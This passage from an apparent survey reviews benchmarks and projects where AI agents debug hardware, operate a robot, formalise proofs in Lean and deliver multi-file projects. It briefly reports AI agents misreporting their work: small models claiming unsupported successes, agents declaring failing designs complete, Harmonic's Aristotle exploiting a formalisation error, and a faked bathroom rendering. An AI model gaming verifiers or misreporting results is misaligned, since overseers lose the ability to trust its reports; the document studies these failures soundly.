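*LoopHIL* (Shah, Sara and colleagues, 2026) gave agents real radios, an energy meter, a spectrum analyser and a logic analyser. The spectrum analyser shows the strength of a signal at each frequency, and the logic analyser records when a pin switches on and off. In the hardest task, a small tag had to send data to a commercial receiver by reflecting another device's radio signal. If the tag's timer is wrong by half a percent, its program compiles and runs normally but the receiver rejects the data, and no single device detects the problem.

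Six models attempted four tasks, first in their developers' ordinary coding agents and then with LoopHIL's tools. They completed 13 of 24 runs in the ordinary agents and 19 of 24 with LoopHIL. On the hardest task, the number of successful models rose from one to five. The models had access to the hardware both times, so the improvement must have come mostly from LoopHIL's tools, checks and expert notes. But each model ran each task only once under each condition, so chance may have affected the size of the gain.

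LoopHIL checks the parts of the radio link in order, stops at the first failure, and reports which device is probably at fault. For example, it measures the outside signal before the tag's reflection, so that an error in the signal doesn't look like a fault in the tag. An engineer debugging the logger can use the same approach, checking the supply voltage before the sensor and the sensor before the memory.

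Shah and colleagues also measured whether agents reported their results honestly. In the runs with ordinary coding agents, the two smallest models reported success seven times with results that the hardware data didn't support, while the larger models never did this.

*JARVIS* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that built and tested a circuit board with no human intervention after the start. It directed a printer that draws circuits in silver ink, a machine that places parts and a robot arm that carries the board. The board was a filter that had to weaken 60 Hz mains hum by at least 40 decibels, to a hundredth of its voltage or less. The agent finished in 2 hours and 39 minutes, and the filter weakened the hum by 50.6 decibels.

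The agent had rehearsed the work in a simulation of the bench, where it found five defects. One was in the test plan, which would have rejected a correct board. An engineer who trusts a bad test like this can spend days looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

The finished filter also weakened some slow signals that it should have let through. The agent attributed this to the load on the filter's output and designed a new board to fix it, but tested the board only in simulation. The explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require building and measuring the new board.

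### Taking control of a robot dog

Engineers often have to get an unfamiliar device to respond before they can look for faults in it. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested this with four-legged robots and eight employees with little robotics experience. Anthropic randomly divided the employees into two teams of four, and only one team could use Claude. In August 2025, each team had a day to make its robot fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with the team's own program, and finally without human control.

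The hardest early task was connecting a computer to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude gave up on the easiest method after believing a false claim online, and the organisers eventually gave it a hint. That team did not get usable data from the lidar, a laser distance sensor, until near the end of the day. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, compared with six for the other team, and took about half as long on the tasks both completed.

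Claude's help didn't prevent basic mistakes. The team that used it told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser caught the robot and switched it off. At another point, the team had a nearly correct map of the robot's position, with the coordinates flipped. Correcting the coordinates immediately would have been quicker, but the team switched to a different method and returned to fix them only after that method failed.

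Claude Opus 4.1, the model the team used, couldn't do the tasks alone. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of them with Claude Opus 4.7 working by itself. A researcher connected the laptop to the robot, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands and its moves from one task to the next. The table gives the average time over three trials.

| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Claude Opus 4.7 alone |
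|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| All five repeated tasks | Didn't finish | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |
| Fetching the ball without human control | Failed | Failed | Failed |

This is fast progress for ten months. However, Anthropic tested its own model on one type of robot, and each human condition had only one team. The test also involved no broken hardware, so the times are evidence of how quickly Claude can learn to operate a device, not of how well it can repair one.

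Fetching remained hard because the ball rolls. The robot has to detect that the ball has gone off course, work out how its last push caused this, and adjust the next one. Claude could get the robot behind the ball and knock the ball toward the starting point, but with poor control. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the robot was capable of it.

### How to grade a diagnosis

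A test of diagnosis should check whether the agent finds the right cause, how many measurements it needs, what it damages and whether its repair removes the fault. An evaluator can plant faults in working devices to know the right cause in advance. Some devices should have no planted fault, because otherwise an agent that always finds something to repair would seem better than it is.

McCabe, Lukens and Huang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?*, used a simulated espresso machine with nine possible faults. In each turn, the agent names a fault, chooses an action such as refilling the tank, and chooses a sensor to read. An agent that guesses at random but never repeats a guess needs an average of

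$$\frac{9 + 1}{2} = 5\ \text{turns}.$$

Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed about 1.7, but two small open models needed 5.2 and 6.8, which is worse than guessing. This was partly due to poor record-keeping, since the open models ran out of turns much less often when McCabe and colleagues gave them a running list of the faults they had already ruled out.

This test is easier than a real repair in one respect, because the agent learns from the simulation at once whether its guess is right, while an engineer has to find out by measuring. McCabe and colleagues point out that a wrong action can damage an appliance, but their efficiency score counts turns, so a destructive action affects it no more than a harmless one. For the logger, an evaluator could instead count minutes and the cost of ruined parts.

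Suppose the evaluator plants a solder bridge in three loggers, and three agents direct the repairs:

| Repair | Names the bridge? | Time | Damage | Current afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records the current, finds the bridge and removes it | Yes | 40 minutes | None | 0.1 mA |
| Replaces parts until the current falls | No | 200 minutes | One torn copper pad | 0.1 mA |
| Fits a cell with ten times the charge | No | 10 minutes | None | 4.2 mA |

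All three loggers would still be running after 30 days, so a test that checked only that would pass them all. The larger cell hides the symptom but would be empty after 100 days. The second agent accidentally removed the bridge when it removed one of the parts. Its logger works, but the agent can't tell the factory how to prevent the fault in the other 999.

The evaluator should measure the current themselves, both at room temperature and at −20 °C, and check that the logger still records correct temperatures. If the agent concludes that the design is at fault, the evaluator can apply the agent's fix to a second board. Giving the agent a video of the failure may also help, as it probably did when Nehme and colleagues had agents redesign their robots.

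## Formalising new mathematics

Measurements can show that a repaired logger works, but it takes a mathematical proof to show that its software will handle every possible temperature record. Formalisation means writing a proof as code that a computer can check. Much of the difficulty lies outside programming, in choosing definitions, stating the theorem, finding gaps in the human-written proof, and planning thousands of smaller results that depend on each other. Mathematics counts as new here if somebody proved it recently or if no formal library contains it yet. Fermat's Last Theorem is new only in the second sense, since Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995.

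### From a definition to a checked proof

Suppose the logger saves memory by storing its first reading and then only the change from each reading to the next. An engineer wants to prove that the readout software always recovers the original record. They first define in Lean what a record is, how the logger compresses it and how the readout restores it. Then they state the theorem. If $E$ compresses a record and $D$ restores it, the claim is that

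$$D(E(r)) = r \quad \text{for every record } r.$$

The engineer splits the proof into lemmas, smaller results that are easier to prove. One lemma might be that adding the change $b - a$ to a reading $a$ gives the next reading $b$. Another might be that if the method works for every record of $n$ readings, it also works for every record of $n + 1$. These lemmas and the obvious case of a single reading together prove the theorem.

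Lean's kernel, a small program, then checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. The engineer has to trust the kernel but not the agent that wrote the proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one of Lean's past bugs, since corrected, which let a bogus proof of a few lines appear as checked. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that two versions are unlikely to share a bug.

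The engineer also lists the axioms that the proof uses. Mathlib, Lean's main community library, relies on three standard ones, but an author can add others, and the kernel accepts them without proof. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) adds an axiom that makes any statement true, to state a famous theorem without proving it. This was a reasonable shortcut because van Doorn disclosed it, but a proof that used such an axiom without disclosure would be worthless. Lean's keyword `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof, has the same effect.

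Finally, experts read the theorem and every definition it uses to decide whether it says what the mathematicians meant. The kernel can't check this.

### When Lean accepts the wrong theorem

The logger's sensor might report temperature as a whole number from 0 to 4,095, so an agent could reasonably use Lean's natural numbers for the readings. Subtraction then stops at zero, as in the earlier theorem about the logger's cell, so 2 − 3 = 0. If the reading falls from 3 to 2, the stored change is 0, and the readout restores 3 instead of 2.

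The theorem is false in this form, and an agent that fails to prove it may discover why. The right fix is to use integers, for which 2 − 3 = −1. But the agent could instead add the hypothesis that readings never fall. Lean would then accept a correct proof of a theorem that doesn't cover loggers whose readings fall, such as one just put in a freezer.

Hypotheses can also contradict each other. Suppose an agent assumes an endless record of whole-number readings in which each reading is higher than the last and none exceeds 4,095. No such record exists, because the readings must eventually pass 4,095. Since anything follows from a contradiction, Lean would accept a proof that the record takes up no memory. A reviewer can guard against this by asking for an example that satisfies all the hypotheses, which Lean can also check.

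Errors in the formal statement have also affected work on real open problems. The AI company Harmonic ran its program Aristotle on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to the mathematical physicist John Baez, Aristotle found a trivial proof for problem 480 by exploiting a formalisation error. An agent that gets credit for any accepted proof has no reason to report such an error or a weak verifier.

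Even a faithful theorem is only about the definitions in Lean. If the logger's firmware stores each change in eight bits, with a range from −128 to 127, a jump of 200 won't fit. The theorem would still be true of $E$ and $D$, but the device would lose data. This gap resembles the simulation gap, and an engineer has to close it by proving something about the firmware or testing it.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

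Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Wiles's proof is 129 pages long and relies on a lot of earlier mathematics that Mathlib didn't contain. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents formalised a simplified version of it in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as Mathlib has. They used about six billion output tokens, or roughly 200,000 for each of the 29,511 theorems in the final proof.

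People contributed very little mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* says that they wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally commented on priorities. This is a big change from Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, which found that an earlier Claude Code could complete many proof steps but still needed a person to manage the project.

The first attempts failed, although the agents could prove individual results. Anthropic reports that the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes as a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent can break a theorem into smaller statements and use them before they are proved, while other agents work on those statements in parallel.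 The platform records which statements are still unproved. It also keeps a plain-language description of each statement, so agents can search for results to reuse. No statement may depend on itself, either directly or through other statements.

With so many theorems, even very reliable agents would fail if they couldn't detect their mistakes. If each proof had a 99.9% chance of being right and nobody checked any of them, the chance that all were right would be

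$$0.999^{29{,}511} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-13}.$$

The kernel solves this problem by rejecting invalid proofs, so agents can try again. Agents that carried a design through several engineering programs had no comparable check after each step, which may partly explain why they nearly always failed.

However, the kernel doesn't flag false statements, and agents can waste days trying to prove one. Other agents therefore usually reviewed each statement before anyone worked on it. On the ninth day, the agents found a false statement at about 10 am, corrected it and finished the part of the proof that depended on it before 1 pm. On the last day, a reviewing agent approved a false lemma because it had argued about a case without computing it. A second agent computed the case and found a counterexample before anyone tried to prove the lemma.

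The agents were worse at estimating how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major component, which they finished that evening. They had also allowed weeks for a later step that took 2 hours and 16 minutes.

Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved on the evening of 17 August. But the platform checks each proof separately and assumes the statements it depends on, so it had not confirmed that the proofs fit together. One agent advised colleagues to say "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". That agent was more careful than those that had declared engineering designs complete when the design files failed the checks.

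Anthropic's team recompiled every theorem outside the platform, then built the whole proof as a single project, with the build set to fail if the proof used `sorry` or any non-standard axiom. The comparator tool confirmed that the final statement matched a reference file fixed in advance, and an independent version of the kernel accepted the proof. To check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, a reader therefore has to understand only one line and the few definitions it uses, rather than all 13 million lines.

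### Finite simple groups in 24 days

The formalisation of the classification of finite simple groups was larger still, and it uncovered errors in published work. A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations of a cube. Larger finite groups break down into simple groups, which don't break down any further. According to the classification, every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. Even stating the classification in full requires defining all 26.

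The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days. The company gave the agents an initial blueprint, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues display as a map of results and sources in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), the project had 108 milestones divided into about 380 smaller tasks.

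| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 days | 24 days |
| Agents | Dozens | Dozens |
| Lean code | 13 million lines | 43.1 million lines |
| Main source | A 1995 account of Wiles's proof | More than 500 articles |
| People's part | The statement and occasional priorities | A blueprint, direction, and expert help with a gap |

Most of the errors were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses, but 34 were more substantial departures from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the classification depends on.

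*The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) defines unbalanced groups using involutions, which are transformations other than the identity that undo themselves when repeated. The centraliser of an involution $t$, written $C_G(t)$, consists of the elements of the group $G$ that give the same result whether applied before or after $t$. $O(G)$ is the largest normal subgroup of $G$ with an odd number of elements, where a normal subgroup is one that can be divided out when breaking a group down. The group is unbalanced if, for some involution $t$, the corresponding subgroup of the centraliser, $O(C_G(t))$, doesn't lie inside $O(G)$.

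For example, the rearrangements of seven cards that use an even number of swaps form a simple group $G$, so $O(G)$ contains only the rearrangement that leaves every card in place. Let $t$ swap cards 1 and 2, and also cards 3 and 4. Rotating cards 5, 6 and 7 commutes with $t$, and the three rotations, including the one that moves nothing, form a normal subgroup of the centraliser. This subgroup has odd order, so it lies in $O(C_G(t))$. That makes $O(C_G(t))$ larger than $O(G)$, so the group is unbalanced.

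The Unbalanced Group Theorem classifies unbalanced groups. 虎嗅网 reports that its 1986 proof relied on a claim that fails for the group PSL₂(49). Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon on a new result, based on Solomon's 1976 work, that fills the gap. The theorem and the classification are both still true.

When an agent can't prove a published claim, either the claim is false, the agent has translated it wrongly, or the agent hasn't found the proof. A counterexample shows that the published claim is false only if the formal claim means the same thing. Experts in the original literature are therefore useful even if they have never written any Lean.

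### A correct proof beside a different paper

Agents expose errors in a paper only if they follow its argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how easily an error can go unnoticed. They gave a chatbot the theorem that

$$x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \geq 0 \quad \text{when } x \geq -1,$$

with a written proof that factorises the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. That is wrong, since at $x = 0$ the product is −1 and the original expression is 1. The right factors are $(x+1)(x-1)^2$. When they asked the chatbot to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factors and produced a proof that passed. The theorem was true all along, but anyone who took the check as approval of the written proof would have been mistaken.

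Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds a function and its first $m$ derivatives by using $m + 4$ derivatives of another function:

$$\|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \leq C_m \|F\|_{C^{m+4}}.$$

The closest result in the Lean code needs bounds on $m + 5$ derivatives. With bounds on only four derivatives, one could apply the paper's version with $m = 0$ but not the checked one. Lean therefore hasn't checked the paper's lemma, though the lemma may still be true. In another case, both the bound and the argument for it were different.

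The main theorem isn't in doubt. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen says the Lean code accurately reflects a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch matters to researchers who want to reuse a lemma from the paper or learn how the proof works.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. This rules out a program that works for every text, but it doesn't prevent experts from checking a particular theorem.

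### New results released as Lean code

How long that check takes depends heavily on the theorem. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude's help, and released about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a written proof. By the next day, the non-profit that develops Lean had run the code and declared full confidence in it. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on one line. Experts can therefore check the statement quickly, although nobody could read the whole proof.

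The statement itself is much harder to check in OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The model's task was to prove that the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object, so the reviewers had to decide whether the Lean code defined the right object. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists compared about a million lines of Lean with the problem. They declared themselves satisfied 15 days after OpenAI's announcement, but said they didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

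In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, disagrees with the claim that this solves half of the official prize problem. He also objects to OpenAI describing related material as a completion of the Standard Model of particle physics, because the construction has no Higgs field. Checking the proof with the kernel can't settle either dispute, since both are about what the checked theorem means.

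### Short proof benchmarks compared with whole projects

A typical short proof benchmark gives an agent a theorem to prove that is already stated in Lean, often from a mathematics competition. The library usually contains the necessary definitions. The benchmark measures whether the agent can find a proof, but not whether it can choose definitions, detect false statements or divide the work among dozens of agents. In the failed attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem, agents could prove lemmas but couldn't keep the project coherent, so a good score on a short proof benchmark could mislead.

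ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) comes closer to a real project. Thirteen of its 134 tasks require large proofs in Lean, and agents get at least 12 hours for each. They can extend a partial proof and receive guidance while they work. These tasks test planning and persistence, but automatic marking still requires someone to decide in advance what the agent must prove.

A separate test could measure how well agents state theorems. Xena's *Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes a team led by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London that has written Lean statements of 50 important recent theorems. An evaluator could give an agent the original papers, ask for statements only, and have experts compare them with the team's. A Lean proof that two statements are equivalent wouldn't show that they match, because any two true theorems are logically equivalent even if they are about different things. The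 evaluator could also plant errors in some statements, such as a missing or contradictory hypothesis, and count how many the agent finds.

### Definitions to reuse and proofs to read

A formal library is useful because later projects can build on it. Math, Inc.'s system turned a paper on packing spheres in 24 dimensions into about 120,000 lines of Lean, but a company representative told Scientific American that Lean still lacked the building blocks for many areas. The Fermat agents built many missing pieces, but often only for the special cases they needed. According to the project's documentation, these results should not be cited as formalisations of the general theorems.

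The Fermat code also has a lot of duplication. In a comparison with human-written work, which Anthropic published, Claude said that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files also appear word for word in another file. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. When the team moved the proof to a newer version of Lean, 19% of the proof files needed individual repairs. A company that relied on such a proof for years would have to pay for this kind of maintenance, even if the mathematics never changed.

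Axiom paid more attention to shared definitions when it formalised the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebra and geometry of about 7,654 pages. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, reports that one of the company's Lean experts at first taught the agents which ways of writing the mathematics were better. The agents chose much of their own work within a loose hierarchy, but the definitions had to stay consistent across some 16 million lines. The company's chief executive says the agents have since developed taste of their own. The best test of that claim would be whether other people can build on the library without rewriting it.

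Buzzard, who has a grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, was asked what was left to do after the agents' proof. In a post quoted by ajs1998 (2026), Buzzard explained that the grant also covers other work, including contributions to Lean's libraries. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard thinks the result shows nothing new about mathematics but a great deal about what formalisation can do. Buzzard also thinks agents' proofs are now robust enough for others to build on, a more favourable view than the duplication might suggest.

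People still write many of the explanations too. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), five leading journals had accepted papers based on Axiom's proofs by May 2026, and mathematicians wrote the accompanying articles. For the logger, the next engineer could learn from an explanation which lemma depends on the first reading being stored in full. Without it, an engineer who wants to save a few more bytes would have to change the code and ask an agent for a new proof. That may soon take little time or money. Anthropic researchers formalised a well-known theorem about sums of three primes in three days with three personal subscriptions. But the engineer would still have to read the new theorem to check that it covers falling temperatures.

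## Whole projects, where the jobs have to fit together

An agent could do every job described so far and still deliver loggers that don't work, because each job relies on facts that another job can change. Multiplying the jobs' success rates doesn't capture this problem, since each job may have been right when the agent finished it.

Somebody has to keep one current version of the facts, so the buyer, the programmer and the case designer all work with the same sensor. Whoever passes on a result has to include what the next person needs to use it correctly. For example, "0.1 mA" is of little use for choosing a cell without the board version, the temperature and how often the logger takes a reading. When a fact changes late, somebody has to work out which finished results depended on it.

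Suppliers and test laboratories also take days to reply. In the meantime, the agent should work on whatever doesn't depend on the answer and keep track of what does. It also needs a cheap way to wait, since nearly all the money spent on the iPhone app experiment went to checking whether Apple had made its decision. Finally, somebody has to decide when the project is done, and no single test covers the whole project.

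### A late change of sensor

Suppose the agent has finished the firmware, the case and the tests when supplier B writes, in the eighth week, that the manufacturer has stopped making the logger's temperature sensor. B can send a substitute immediately for $2.40, 20 cents less than the original.

Switching to the substitute saves $200 on 1,000 sensors, but the agent has to cancel the old order, correct the parts list and confirm that the substitute fits the same copper pads. If the datasheet gives the accuracy only down to −10 °C, the agent also has to ask about the accuracy at −20 °C and wait for an answer.

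The firmware has to change because the old sensor took 30 milliseconds to measure the temperature and the new one takes 250. A program that still waits 30 milliseconds will get the previous reading. Nobody would notice this on a bench, where the temperature hardly changes between readings.

Lengthening the wait creates a problem for the battery budget. Suppose the processor stays awake while it waits, the board draws 3 mA during that time, and the logger takes a reading every 30 seconds. The extra 220 milliseconds add

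$$3\ \text{mA} \times \frac{0.22\ \text{s}}{30\ \text{s}} = 0.022\ \text{mA}$$

to the average current. A logger that used 0.100 mA now uses 0.122 mA, which is over the allowance of 0.114 mA, and its cell lasts about 341 days even at room temperature. The agent can fix this by letting the processor sleep while the sensor measures, but that means changing the firmware again.

The new sensor is also 0.9 mm taller, and the housing has a gap of only 0.6 mm above the old one. The agent could cut a recess into the lid, thinning it from 2.0 mm to 1.5 mm. Bending stress in a flat plate is roughly proportional to one over the thickness squared, so if a falling crate used to cause a stress of 20 MPa there, it now causes

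$$20 \times \left(\frac{2.0}{1.5}\right)^2 \approx 35.6\ \text{MPa}.$$

That affects the test report. Tests on ten plastic bars had supported the claim that at least 90% of cases can take 35.3 MPa, which was enough when the highest stress in the case was 34 MPa. The measurements are still correct, but they no longer show that the case is strong enough. The agent has to find another way to make room for the sensor or test a stronger plastic. It also has to repeat the cold test of the logger's accuracy, because the earlier test used a different sensor from the one customers will receive.

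### Scoring the stages and the final package

*DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can keep a project consistent as it changes. The team, from Humanlaya, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and other organisations, worked with 13 experts to reconstruct 11 real projects: four in finance, two in medicine, and one each in design, data operations, strategy, audit and law. None is in engineering, but the agents face much the same problem as in the logger project, because they work from their own earlier files and nobody replaces a wrong file with a correct one. Of the 661 input files, 64% arrive after a project has begun, and simulated clients comment on the work.

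The projects have 150 subtasks in total. A language model marks each subtask using only the information available at the time. It then marks the final package on the quality of each file, whether the files agree with each other, and whether the recipient could use the package as a whole. Experts checked 478 of the model's verdicts, all on one agent's work in three projects, and agreed with 93% of them.

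| System | Average subtask score | Average final package score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.8 | 65.0 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.7 | 63.7 | 13.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 73.2 | 60.4 | 12.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.7 | 59.4 | 11.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.9 | 58.2 | 15.8 |
| GLM 5.2 | 63.0 | 44.5 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 58.1 | 40.4 | 17.7 |

Claude Opus 5 scored at least 90 points on half of the subtasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so on 36%. Of the 77 final packages the seven systems produced, 69 scored below the average score of their own subtasks.

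One of the largest drops came in the Qixiang project, in which agents examined a manufacturing group's finances for an investor. Claude averaged 88.4 on the subtasks, but its final package scored 54.6. Such a drop is possible because subtask scores stay fixed even when the facts later change. A schedule of payments can earn full marks in one subtask and be wrong after the client corrects an amount. If the agent doesn't update the schedule, the final package can lose marks for the schedule, for the forecast that uses it and for the disagreement between the two.

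GLM 5.2 made this kind of mistake in the same project. When the client corrected a payment from 48.4 million yuan to 42.5 million, the agent recorded the new amount in a change note but left the old one in the schedule used for the calculation. Liu and colleagues don't list which marks Claude lost, but all seven systems dropped by at least 16 points on Qixiang, so the cause was probably not a single slip by Claude.

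The drops don't measure how much the work deteriorated, because the two scores use partly different criteria. Some of the lost marks are for requirements that no subtask had tested. Each system also attempted each project only once, and both leading models now have successors. However, the agents' files contain clear examples of facts that they failed to carry through:

- GPT-5.6 Sol accepted in an audit summary that nobody had verified whether the records were complete, but left a claim that they were complete in the detailed workpaper.
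- Gemini 3.8 Flash noted in a closing memo that some calibration data had arrived, while its task list still gave the missing data as the reason for the delay.
- DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recorded that a client wanted a chest of drawers instead of a dressing table, but kept the dressing table in its list of current decisions.

Agents are much better at responding to a reviewer's comment than at making the changes it requires elsewhere in the project. In the audit project, all seven systems directly addressed the issues a reviewer raised. Only four passed the check that the correction had reached the other affected files, and only one passed the check that a reader could trace it from file to file.

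Some agents can also repair their own earlier work. In an investigation of suspicious payments, Claude scored zero on the second subtask because it hadn't submitted a workbook. It noticed the omission during the third subtask and rebuilt the workbook, with 3,327 transactions, because later analysis needed it. Its final package scored 84.1, the best of the seven.

Agents score much lower when only fully completed tasks count. OSWorld 2.0 tests office work on a computer, with tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. Clark reports in *Import AI 464* that the best agent at the time earned 54.8% with partial credit but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks. It struggled most with conflicting information and changing requirements. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) has more than 1,000 tasks, which over 250 industry experts helped develop, all from industries that don't involve physical work.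 On its hardest tier, the average rate of full success was below 1%. That average covers many combinations of model and software from June 2026, so the best agents today may do considerably better.

### Freelance projects with a fixed brief

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses work that freelancers have already completed, mostly for paying clients. The team recruited 358 freelancers through Upwork, a freelance hiring website, and bought samples of their past work, collecting 550 projects. They added some from other sources and kept 240 after removing those that didn't suit a repeatable test. Each project includes a brief, the client's files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

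Three people compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. A project passes if the majority says yes, and there is no partial credit. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Judges agreed 94.4% of the time, perhaps partly because early agents made obvious mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues expect less agreement as the work improves.

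Upwork has nine categories under engineering and architecture, and the index includes three of them: 3D modelling and CAD, building and landscape architecture, and interior and trade show design. The index also includes product design, which Upwork counts as creative work. It has no electrical, mechanical or civil engineering, so it could include a job like designing the logger's case, but not one like designing its circuit. The automation rate also covers videos, music and logos, so it doesn't measure engineering alone.

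The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, which created the index, tested agents in October 2025 and again in July 2026. The best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% in the first test, and Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1% in the second. The Decoder reports that the 16.1% figure covered 218 projects, because Anthropic's model became unavailable before the agents could attempt the other 22. If it had failed all of those, the rate would have been 14.6%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8%.

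Part of this increase came from giving agents more time, larger budgets and feedback. In 2025, an attempt cost $2.34 on average, and many agents had a default limit of one hour. In July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, and Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project. A second agent also criticised each piece of work as a demanding client might, and the first agent revised it.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the rate rose again in November, to 41.3%, or about 99 of the 240 projects. Its table gives 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1, the previous version. With 240 projects, a gap of 20 points is too large to be chance. But Anthropic was reporting on its own model, and its product page doesn't say who judged the work.

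Pass rates depend heavily on the judge. In July, the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge adjusted to match human verdicts on older models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people passed 6.3%. To catch a faked rendering, such as GPT-5.5's picture of a redesigned bathroom, a judge has to open the 3D model and look at its shape. The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it would be useful for choosing between agents.

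The index leaves out any work that requires talking with the client, working in a team, doing something physical or waiting to see whether the result succeeds. In 2025, the researchers told the agents not to ask questions. They chose projects whose briefs contained everything necessary, and nothing changes after the agent starts. An agent could therefore score perfectly and still fail to notice that a new sensor makes a test report invalid.

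This may help to explain the surprising finding that agents were no less likely to succeed at projects that had taken people longer. A drawing job can take a person a long time without involving many decisions that depend on each other, whereas engineering projects are often long because of such decisions.

Ordinary office work also remains difficult for the newest models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A few weeks earlier, in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the marks on such tasks.

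### Research projects without a fixed target

A freelance client usually knows what the result should look like, but a researcher often has to work that out. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do this, as part of CRUX, the project behind the iPhone app experiment. They used the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was how to detect when the data in a table has shifted away from the kind a model was built to handle.

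For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, rented processors and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. Its advantages are that the agent can't look up the answer and that the graders have spent months on the same question. The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

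The agents did almost all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed one bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The researchers read the logs and identified five reasons why the papers failed. The right-hand column gives invented equivalents for the logger.

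| Failure | What the agents did | A similar mistake with the logger |
|---|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what is good enough | Drew broad conclusions from small, hand-picked or artificial data | Approving the new sensor after one reading at room temperature |
| Uncreative response to criticism | Added caveats when reviews found basic flaws | Warning customers that the cell may not last a year |
| Failure to start again | Dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, then never fundamentally changed approach | Trimming the lid again and again when the case needs a new layout |
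| Poor awareness of time and money | Stopped with more than half of the model budget unspent | Skipping the second cold test with a week to spare |
| Instruction drift, or losing track of instructions during a long run | Exceeded the page limit in both papers | Forgetting that large orders need approval |

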